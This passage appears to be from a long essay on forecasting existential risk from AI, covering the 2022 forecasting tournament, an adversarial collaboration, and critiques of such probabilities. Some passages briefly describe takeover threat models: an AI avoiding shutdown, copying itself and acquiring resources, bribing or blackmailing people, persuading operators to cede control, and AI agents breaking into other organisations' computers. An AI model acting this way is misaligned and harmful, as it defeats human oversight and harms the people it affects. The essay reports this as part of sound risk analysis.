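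Alexander took complaints about the quality of the discussion more seriously. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, had written that the tournament spread its participants over 59 questions when they should have concentrated on a few cruxes. McCluskey had met nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of the superforecasters he argued with dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Alexander suspected that many participants were meeting the arguments about extinction for the first time, and that they could not absorb them in a few months while also working on a dozen other questions.

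The tournament also took place before the release of ChatGPT, but most participants already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed about what would happen afterwards. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction rose only from 0.38 to 1 percent. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, and most kept their old views. Alexander concluded that the disagreement was real and lowered his own estimate to between 20 and 25 percent, still several times the experts' figure.

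### Eight weeks of structured argument

The institute designed its next project, an adversarial collaboration, partly to answer such complaints. In this format, people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which they ran in April and May 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

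The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had each put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of them. Because the organisers picked both groups for their views, the two medians don't show how common either opinion is among forecasters or experts.

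Participants were paid by the hour. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. Everyone debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the points their disagreement depended on.

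The forecasters used a strict definition of existential catastrophe: either humanity dies out, or, for at least a million years, its population stays below a million or the world economy stays below a trillion dollars a year. A permanent tyranny over billions of people would not count, nor would a future in which AI took all power but left people alive and prosperous. The concerned group's 20 percent is therefore more pessimistic than the same figure would be under Carlsmith's broader definition.

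| Catastrophe by 2100, in percent | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25 | 20 | 2.4 to 55 |
| Sceptics | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.0001 to 2 |

By the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned group and the highest among the sceptics were less than half a percentage point apart. The sceptics' own estimates differed by as much as a factor of 20,000.

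The small change in the medians had little to do with arguments from the other side. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

Rosenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the disagreement didn't come from a lack of time or understanding, since each group could summarise the other's case well. They call the evidence moderate in one place and strong in another, and moderate is fairer. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the concerned group's list of its own best arguments began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' list of that group's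 best arguments left this claim out. If the sceptics never took it in, they missed the main reason someone might start from a high estimate.

### One crux in numbers

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen. They could do this because, as with Carlsmith's chain, a consistent person's estimates for the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, must average to her current estimate.

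The crux that promised to bring the groups closest together concerned METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Yael, a concerned participant, and Blake, a sceptic (both names are aliases). Their answers, in percent, were:

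| | Yael | Blake | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the testers find these abilities | 31.5 | 15 | |
| Catastrophe, present estimate | 22.9 | 0.20 | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if they find them | 30.5 | 0.22 | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if they do not | 19.4 | 0.196 | 19.2 |

To calculate how far apart the two should expect to be in 2030, the organisers needed a single probability for the finding. Like Bates, they used the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2 percent. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, about 5 percent of the disagreement, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

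The gap narrows only if the testers find nothing. If they find the abilities, it widens in percentage points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's estimate hardly moves. On Yael's own figures, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster doesn't expect her own estimate to change on average. The small expected reduction therefore depends entirely on giving some weight to Blake's view that the testers will probably find nothing.

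Blake was unusually unmoved by the question. The median sceptic would raise the estimate tenfold after such a finding, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but gave the finding only a 1 percent chance. The limit Carlsmith noted means a tenfold rise can have at most a 10 percent chance, so sceptics were bound to expect small changes. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, are relevant to this question but don't settle it by themselves, because it requires testers to conclude that models have all three abilities.

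### Whose change of mind would count

The other cruxes show that the groups would learn from different events. These are some of the median answers, in percent:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20 | 6 | 3 | 0.1 |
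| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5 percent | 30 | 28 | 5 | 1 |
| Careful experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5 | 40 | 2 | 0.2 |

Of the questions due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would become far more optimistic if alignment researchers did, but the median sceptic would not change their forecast at all. A sceptic with the alias Gus explained that these researchers "think very differently to me", so if they couldn't convince him now, their later views need not affect his either. There is a reason for this beyond loyalty, since people whose judgement you trust have probably seen good evidence if they change their minds, but you can't infer the same about people whose judgement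 you distrust.

The median member of each group would not change their estimate in response to some widely discussed developments, such as the American economy growing by 4 percent a year until 2030 or the US government requiring companies to test AI systems before release. Participants disagreed about what explosive economic growth would mean. If world output grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, ten participants would become more worried about extinction because they saw such growth as a sign of dangerous power, and eight would become less worried because they saw it as a sign that people can control powerful AI.

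Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that near-term questions explain only a small part of the disagreement, roughly 5 to 10 percent for any one crux. However, they never asked what participants would think if several of these events happened together. A sceptic who would dismiss one alarming test result might become more concerned if a test result, a deadly accident and a rigged election all occurred within the same two years.

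The conditional answers are also unstable. One question asked participants to imagine two separate events by 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The concerned participants' answers implied that such events would raise their median estimate of catastrophe to 37 percent when they had ten minutes to answer, but lower it to 17 percent when they had an hour. In the longer version, one of them answered 90 percent and another 6 percent. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies would not change their estimates much, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of news about policy.

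### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came closer when the organisers asked about more kinds of harm and a longer period. The harms were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10, in each case because of AI. The median probabilities that at least one of them would happen were, in percent:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
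|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 | 7.6 |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3 | 12 |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 | 20 |
| None of them by 3023 | 60 | 70 |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100 because each figure is a separate median. The organisers conclude from the last row that the sceptics saw about a 30 percent chance of serious harm within a thousand years, and the concerned group about 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time. This is accurate only if "catastrophe" includes a world in which everyone survives but most people are miserable.

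How much closer the groups came depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median is about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms by 2100, it is less than five times as high, but the gap grows from 20 to 27 percentage points. The gap is smaller on both measures only over the full thousand years. The wider definition of harm therefore accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, and the longer period accounts for the rest.

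Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median probability was 88 percent among the concerned and 90 percent among the sceptics. But their median estimates of the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. Alexander had guessed that the superforecasters doubted the step from AGI to superintelligence, and these answers support his guess.

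### How the sceptics defend their figure

The sceptics reason from how slowly the world usually changes. Blake argued that people often predict the end of an old technology and underestimate how attached its users are to it. Ash doubted that robots would soon be able to do most human tasks, because machines are so hard to keep running. Several sceptics expected a long tail of important jobs that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and thought companies or governments might choose not to use a powerful AI they had built. The date mattered most to James, who said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later.

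The sceptics also stressed how hard it is to kill everyone. Flint described humans as "resilient and diverse in locations and conditions", and thought an AI would have to be relentlessly determined to find them all. The median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32 percent for the concerned group. Dividing each group's median for existential catastrophe by its median for mass killing is only a rough guide, but it suggests that sceptics expected about one in eight such disasters to end in existential catastrophe, and the concerned group about five in eight. Human resilience accounts for part of the gap, but the sceptics also considered mass killing far less likely.

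The sceptics also did not see why an AI would want to kill anyone. Blake pointed out that people have never tried to exterminate every cockroach on Earth. Gus thought a conscious AI might feel anything from benevolence to hatred, and gave a 15 percent chance that it would seek our extinction. He thought a few of the sceptics considered that figure high. If we accept his 15 percent and the group's 90 percent for powerful AI by 2100, we can reach 0.12 percent only if the remaining steps, including the AI becoming strong enough and then succeeding before 2100, have a joint probability of less than 1 percent. The low figure therefore requires great confidence in human defences, in slow progress, or in both.

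### How the concerned group defends its figure

The concerned participants thought the sceptics were relying on the wrong precedent. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, but never alongside anything more intelligent. They preferred the example of humans arriving on new continents, where many large mammals soon died out. Pascal said that base rates, the frequencies of past events, are not much help if AI can make the economy grow by 15 percent a year. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

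This is the reference-class problem again, and neither precedent fits well. The mammals did not build the humans who hunted them, and could not test those humans first or switch them off. No technology in past centuries could make its own plans. Someone who gives both precedents some weight will reach an estimate between those of the two groups, but the precedents don't determine how much weight each deserves.

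The concerned group argued more specifically that alignment is hard. Stella noted that many competent people had worked on it for years with little progress. Riley described an AI that preserves human civilisation and its independence as a "very narrow and delicate target", which developers would miss unless they aimed for it. Stella also argued that caution by some developers would not be enough. They could make a system safe by limiting what it can do, but someone would eventually build one with an open-ended goal, and the limited system might then be too weak to stop it. Quentin answered the objection about robots by saying that an AI could act through computers, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.

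Teshi, also from the concerned group, thought the two sides built their estimates in opposite directions, as Carlsmith and Soares had. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction, which Teshi called "default-success", while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival, which Teshi called "default-failure". If Teshi is right, each side's estimate depends largely on which steps it chose to list. The project did not test this, because its cruxes were single events.

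Several sceptics named the number of steps as their main disagreement with the concerned group, and they generally distrusted long theoretical arguments. One commenter on the institute's summary thought the concerned group had to use such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while people who predict continuity can point to the record. Another commenter accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. That commenter also thought an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record. The strength of this last point depends on how good their record is on AI.

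### The record on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Three of the AI questions concerned scores on standard tests: MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The groups had given these probabilities, in percent, to what actually happened:

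| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU score | 25 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

Each of the four outcomes favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. All four probably happened because language models improved faster than expected, so the combined factor is probably much closer to the factor for a single question than to the product of all four, which is about 65. Multiplying the factors would be correct if the outcomes were independent, but here it would count the same surprise four times.

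*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the experts' lead also disappears when the other subjects are included, leaving the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts may simply expect technology to move faster, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

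Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The accuracy record therefore gives no reason to prefer 3 percent to 0.38 percent, or the reverse, and critics of such forecasts doubt that anyone can measure skill on events this rare. The record is an even less direct test of the concerned group's 20 percent, because the tournament's experts were not the people who gave that figure. The organisers also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suspect that people look harder for confirming evidence when nobody will soon prove them wrong, though the same pattern would appear if the danger really is further off.

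The institute's 2025 and 2026 surveys show superforecasters coming to expect more from AI, as the concerned group would have expected. But those results concern how important AI will be and when AGI will arrive, and the superforecasters of 2022 still gave extinction a 1 percent chance even when they assumed AGI by 2070. Faster progress should matter more to a sceptic like James, whose low estimate depended on dangerous AI arriving after 2100.

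Many of the tournament's remaining questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

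## The objection that these numbers are speculation and should not guide governments

The 2022 tournament gave no reason to prefer the experts' 3 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should use neither. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that nobody can give a sceptic a good reason to accept any particular figure.

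They ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would act on that number without seeing their evidence. They think people are less careful about AI because most published probabilities come from a grounded method, so readers give guesses the same trust.

### Frequencies, models and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a trusted model, or her own judgement.

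Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent, but an error that small is acceptable to an insurance company. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, suggests that Greece leaving the euro could have been classed as a failed negotiation or as a country withdrawing from an international agreement. For extinction by AI, people have proposed extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these includes a case of someone building a superintelligent AI or losing control of one, and forecasters are most unsure about those two steps. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasts of AI extinction differ from political forecasts only in degree.

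A good model can replace past cases as the basis for a probability. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this exact because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the only thing left uncertain is which bust contains it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroid impact is the only existential risk for which both methods work. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They extend that relationship to impacts larger than any ever seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics show how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture around the world. The risk is the estimated frequency of impacts above that size.

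Recorded frequencies would not be enough without the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries the same extrapolation with terrorism. Researchers had recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a regular pattern in how much rarer the deadlier attacks were. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of three in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously. The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of deaths, but the extrapolation extends it by a further factor of about ten million, and a slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times lower. The pattern also changed considerably during the 50 years. There is much more reason to trust an extrapolation about asteroids, because they don't change their behavior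 as terrorists do.

For AI, some researchers have tried to build a model by assuming that a human-level system needs about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such assumptions as far weaker than those about asteroids. Even if the model gave a correct answer, it would only help show when such a system might exist, not whether people could control it.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12 percent or more and a quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. Forecasters suggested, for example, that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, that it might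 cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

This objection is strongest for the later steps of a chain, such as Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. Even Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast an earlier step, progress towards capable AI.

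A reader commenting on the essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology pointed out another difference between asteroids and AI. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action and give the risk if nobody does anything. A government can use that estimate to judge whether a programme to deflect asteroids is worth the money. Without human action, there would be no AI and so no risk from it. It is also not obvious what "doing nothing" about AI risk would mean, because companies make their products controllable partly in order to sell them. Bengio tried to define it by assuming that society keeps its present structure and regulations. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI, but a forecaster could still compare the risk under two specific policies, which a single figure such as 20 percent does not do.

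### What a track record can show

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might ask people to trust her record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that her scores would not reveal whether she overestimates rare events by a factor of thousands. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1 percent, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. The first may have earned that record on everyday questions while overestimating rare events.

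In the example, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, but never states a probability below a minimum, ε (epsilon), set at 1 percent. F is the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts it would take to see this in their average scores.

The two differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. G is wrong by at most ε on those events. The Brier score squares errors, so G's average loss is proportional to ε² on those events and to ε × ε² = ε³ over all events. The logarithmic score grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It penalises the same errors more heavily, with an average loss proportional to ε on those events and to ε² over all events.

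Luck also affects the scores, and its effect on an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. To see a difference of size d, N must therefore be roughly 1/d². That gives 1/ε⁴ forecasts for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score:

| Lowest probability G ever gives | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 million | 1 trillion |
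| 5 percent | 160,000 | 64 million |
| 10 percent | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 20 percent | 625 | about 15,600 |

Narayanan and Kapoor give numbers only for 1 percent. All these figures leave out constant factors, which would make them larger without changing the pattern. Nobody will make a hundred million forecasts, but an active forecaster can make hundreds or thousands. A forecaster who habitually reported small probabilities as 20 percent would soon have a visibly worse record. The calculation is therefore a strong argument about whether the risk is 1 percent or one in a million, but a much weaker one about Bengio's 20 percent.

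Even for 1 percent, the enormous numbers of forecasts are needed only if F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores similarly and mostly cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly a hundred thousand forecasts for either score. Looking only at the events that G rated at 1 percent would take fewer still. If G gave 500 events a 1 percent chance and was right, about five should happen, and the chance that none does is less than 1 percent. If the true probabilities were one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". In practice, though, few forecasters have answered hundreds of questions about events this rare.

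Another objection, which applies equally to estimates of 1 percent and 20 percent, is that skill at forecasting one kind of event need not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor would not believe a forecaster who predicted an alien landing, even if she had an excellent record on elections. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters without waiting until 2100, does not resolve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that participants in future tournaments will start from the published 2022 medians and adjust them only slightly, so forecasts may converge without new evidence.

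Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, shares the doubt about forecasters' skill. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), he notes that forecasters learn that the world usually changes more slowly than people expect. That rule works well for the next six months but may be badly wrong for the next fifty years. He quotes Tetlock's 2015 statement that there was no evidence anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky hits. A later study found that experts had forecast some slow-moving political trends 25 years ahead with a Brier score of 0.07. Sempere thinks this "isn't terrible", but it may not have taken much skill if such trends seldom change.

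### Whether the figures are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief can reasonably lead them to worry that the change will be for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Forecasting also attracts many people from effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction. People who forecast extinction never get results that would correct a shared error, whereas election forecasters who all favoured the party in power would discover their mistake within a few elections.

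They also think the scoring rules reward high answers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a figure near the top of her range. They specify in a footnote that the best answer is the mean of the range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or one in a million, she should say about 1 percent. They object that a median might better express what she believes. But the mean is the right summary for a decision, as it was for the products in Bates's simulation, so this incentive does not inflate the answer.

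Sempere describes a pressure in the opposite direction. Suppose a worldwide catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, or about once in 50 years. Until it happens, people who say "about 0 percent" will have a better record than people who say 2 percent, although the second group is right. There is a two-in-three chance that no catastrophe happens in the first 20 years. Even after 50 years and one catastrophe, the total Brier scores, where lower is better, would be nearly equal, at 1.00 for a forecaster who always said 0 and 0.98 for one who always said 2 percent. The logarithmic score would give the first forecaster an infinite penalty, but only once the catastrophe had happened.

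Narayanan and Kapoor know that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they list only biases that would make the estimates too high. They do this because people cite high estimates to justify restrictions on freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but a one-sided list of biases can't show what the true probability is.

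titotal gives a striking example of how little it takes to change people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. For extinction caused by AI it was 2 percent. The institute then asked members of the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events such as death by lightning, with odds of 1 in 300,000. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. The second figure is 600,000 times lower than 2 percent.

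titotal explains the drop by anchoring. Someone who has just read about lightning thinks of tiny numbers, while a question about percentages suggests an answer between 1 and 100. At least one set of answers must be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more, and the experiment doesn't show which. Its participants were members of the public who may never have thought about the question before, so specialists might be harder to influence. But authors of chains nearly always use percentages too. Carlsmith's lowest figure for any step was 40 percent, and if the right figure for one of his premises had been 1 in 10,000, nothing about the format would have suggested it to him.

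Modesty can also produce high estimates. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano within 50 years at 5 percent, because he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't happen. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Ed assumes that an event he knows nothing about must be reasonably likely, but people can know little about an event and still be right to think it very improbable. The same assumption may affect AI forecasts, although there is no scientific estimate to compare them with. titotal concludes that existential risk estimates are too uncertain to be informative.

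### Vague terms and weak links

Forecasters need precise questions, and Sempere thinks the important questions about AI are seldom precise. A colleague of his knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". If a question stays vague, forecasters interpret it differently without noticing. Making it precise takes a lot of work, and the result may no longer be the question people cared about.

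Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question on which users, at the time, gave a 96 percent chance that machine intelligence would equal human intelligence before 2040. The question defined equality by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96 percent but thought it hardly mattered for policy. If they believed the forecast in the ordinary sense of the words, they say, they would want governments to treat a safe transition to AGI as a global priority.

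Changing what a term means causes more error in a chain of estimates than in a single forecast. Suppose someone uses the 96 percent as her first step, then estimates the chance that an AI able to outwit every government would cause a catastrophe. The two figures are about different kinds of AI, so multiplying them is an error even if both are correct. Carlsmith avoided this by defining his APS systems at length, though some of his reviewers may still have pictured different systems.

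Sempere also fears that no one may be considering the possibility that turns out to be correct. He points out that almost all observers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed to foresee the rise of language models. He still does not want to abandon forecasting, because people who write scenarios instead may be even more certain that they know what is coming, and they have no way of noticing when all their scenarios are poor.

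In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator and later helped lead Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to use such reasoning without relying on it completely. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever follows from the guesses. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several separate perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits the weight of each according to how likely it is to survive further investigation.

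Karnofsky's example of sequence thinking is a chain about cryonics. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that would make signing up worthwhile, and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 percent. If the true figure for just one of them were 1 in 100,000, or if he had left out a condition that unlikely, the result would be completely wrong. Overestimating a step can distort the result far more than underestimating it. Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment can be too low by a factor of 2.5 at most, because no probability exceeds 1, but there is no limit to how many times too high it could be. Karnofsky's worry is the reverse of Yudkowsky's, which was that people who build chains give middling probabilities to steps that are nearly certain, though the same chain can contain both errors.

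Karnofsky does not want people to treat an uncertain probability as a very low one. Suppose someone calculates that research on space colonisation does far more good than vaccinating children. A sequence thinker could cut the estimate by 95 percent for uncertainty, and further for other doubts, and still favour the research because the original estimate was so large. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one weak point in favour of the research, however large the estimate. She would probably choose the vaccines, and she would not have to decide how likely space colonisation is.

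One of the essay's readers reasoned about AI in much this way, listing five things that must go wrong before an AI can take over. The reader gave them probabilities of 95, 65, 20, 50 and 15 percent, which multiply to about 1 percent, but wanted an even lower estimate because predictions of doom resemble those of apocalyptic cults and detailed predictions about the distant future usually fail.

A government that followed Karnofsky would treat a chain as one consideration among several. But his method does not determine how much weight the chain should get, and he admits that cluster thinking is hard to describe formally. It also favours conventional views, since he demands stronger arguments for stranger conclusions. That protects people from clever mistakes, but it would also make them slow to react to an unprecedented danger. Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is better for discussion and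 for discovering enormously important ideas.

### What a number adds to words

Scott Alexander defended giving probabilities to unique events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the post. They accept that such probabilities make sense in principle, and object only to governments acting on these extinction estimates.

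Alexander mainly argues that people need a way to express how likely they think something is. It is "very unlikely" that humans will reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the second would break the known laws of physics. Adding more phrases helps a little, but percentages provide a hundred options that everybody understands.

He also rejects the complaint that stating a number implies more knowledge than its author has. A person should give heads a 50 percent probability on a fair coin, and also on a coin that she knows is bent but not in which direction. She knows much more about the fair coin, but the probability describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, not how much information it is based on. She can say separately how much evidence she has if anyone wants to know.

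A government should ask how strong the evidence behind a probability is, because two risks of 10 percent can call for different policies if scientists could soon learn more about one of them, as with the houses in Bates's example. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to consider both the quality of the evidence and how widely reasonable people disagree. They think AI forecasts rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them.

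Some people object that quoting Bengio's 20 percent does not answer an argument that the risk is low. Alexander compares quoting the figure to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Such a statement is not an argument, but it tells people that someone who knows the subject has found the arguments convincing, and they can go and read them. The comparison is right about the kind of statement but overstates the evidence behind it. Climatologists overwhelmingly agree with each other and have long records of measurements, whereas other AI experts give figures far above and far below Bengio's.

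A product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that they make claims about likelihood too. They describe policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", for example, and the manager points out that a reader can't tell whether this means one in a thousand or one in a billion. The manager also defends forecasts that change, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a sign of unreliability. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their forecast was 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing articles for and against the idea. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows how numbers can help people follow a changing situation, but these forecasters could see troop movements and learned the answer within weeks, while forecasters of extinction have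 no comparable signs to follow.

### What governments may do with them

Besides questioning the accuracy of these forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify must therefore explain why to the people who would be worse off. A forecaster's estimate of 10 percent is not an explanation unless the forecaster can give the reasons behind it.

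Critics worry most about officials who put the numbers into a cost-benefit calculation. With a population of eight billion, a 1 percent risk of everyone dying amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01 percent risk to 800,000. Either could justify great expense, and the first might seem to justify stopping AI development. If the calculation also counts everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability is enough to justify such measures. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

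Some critics who raise this objection recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This rule would exclude any measure whose only benefit is to reduce the risk. A flood barrier would fail the same test, because it would waste money if floods were very unlikely. A government that applied the rule strictly would still be relying on an estimate, because it would be acting as if the risk were close to zero.

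A reader argued in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is low, but asked whether they should not also help if it is high. This is the best reply to the essay, because it accepts the whole case against the numbers and shows that the case weakens reassuring claims as much as alarming ones. The objection does not prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, since they promised to argue for their claim about restrictions in a later essay, but they need separate evidence for it.

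Another reader borrowed an example in which we learn from a reliable source that aliens will arrive in 20 years, and nothing else about them. We would have no reference class and hardly any theory, but nobody would conclude that governments should do nothing. If people could influence what the aliens wanted, it would be worth spending a great deal to try. But the example treats the aliens' arrival as certain, while part of the dispute about AI is whether anyone will build such a system.

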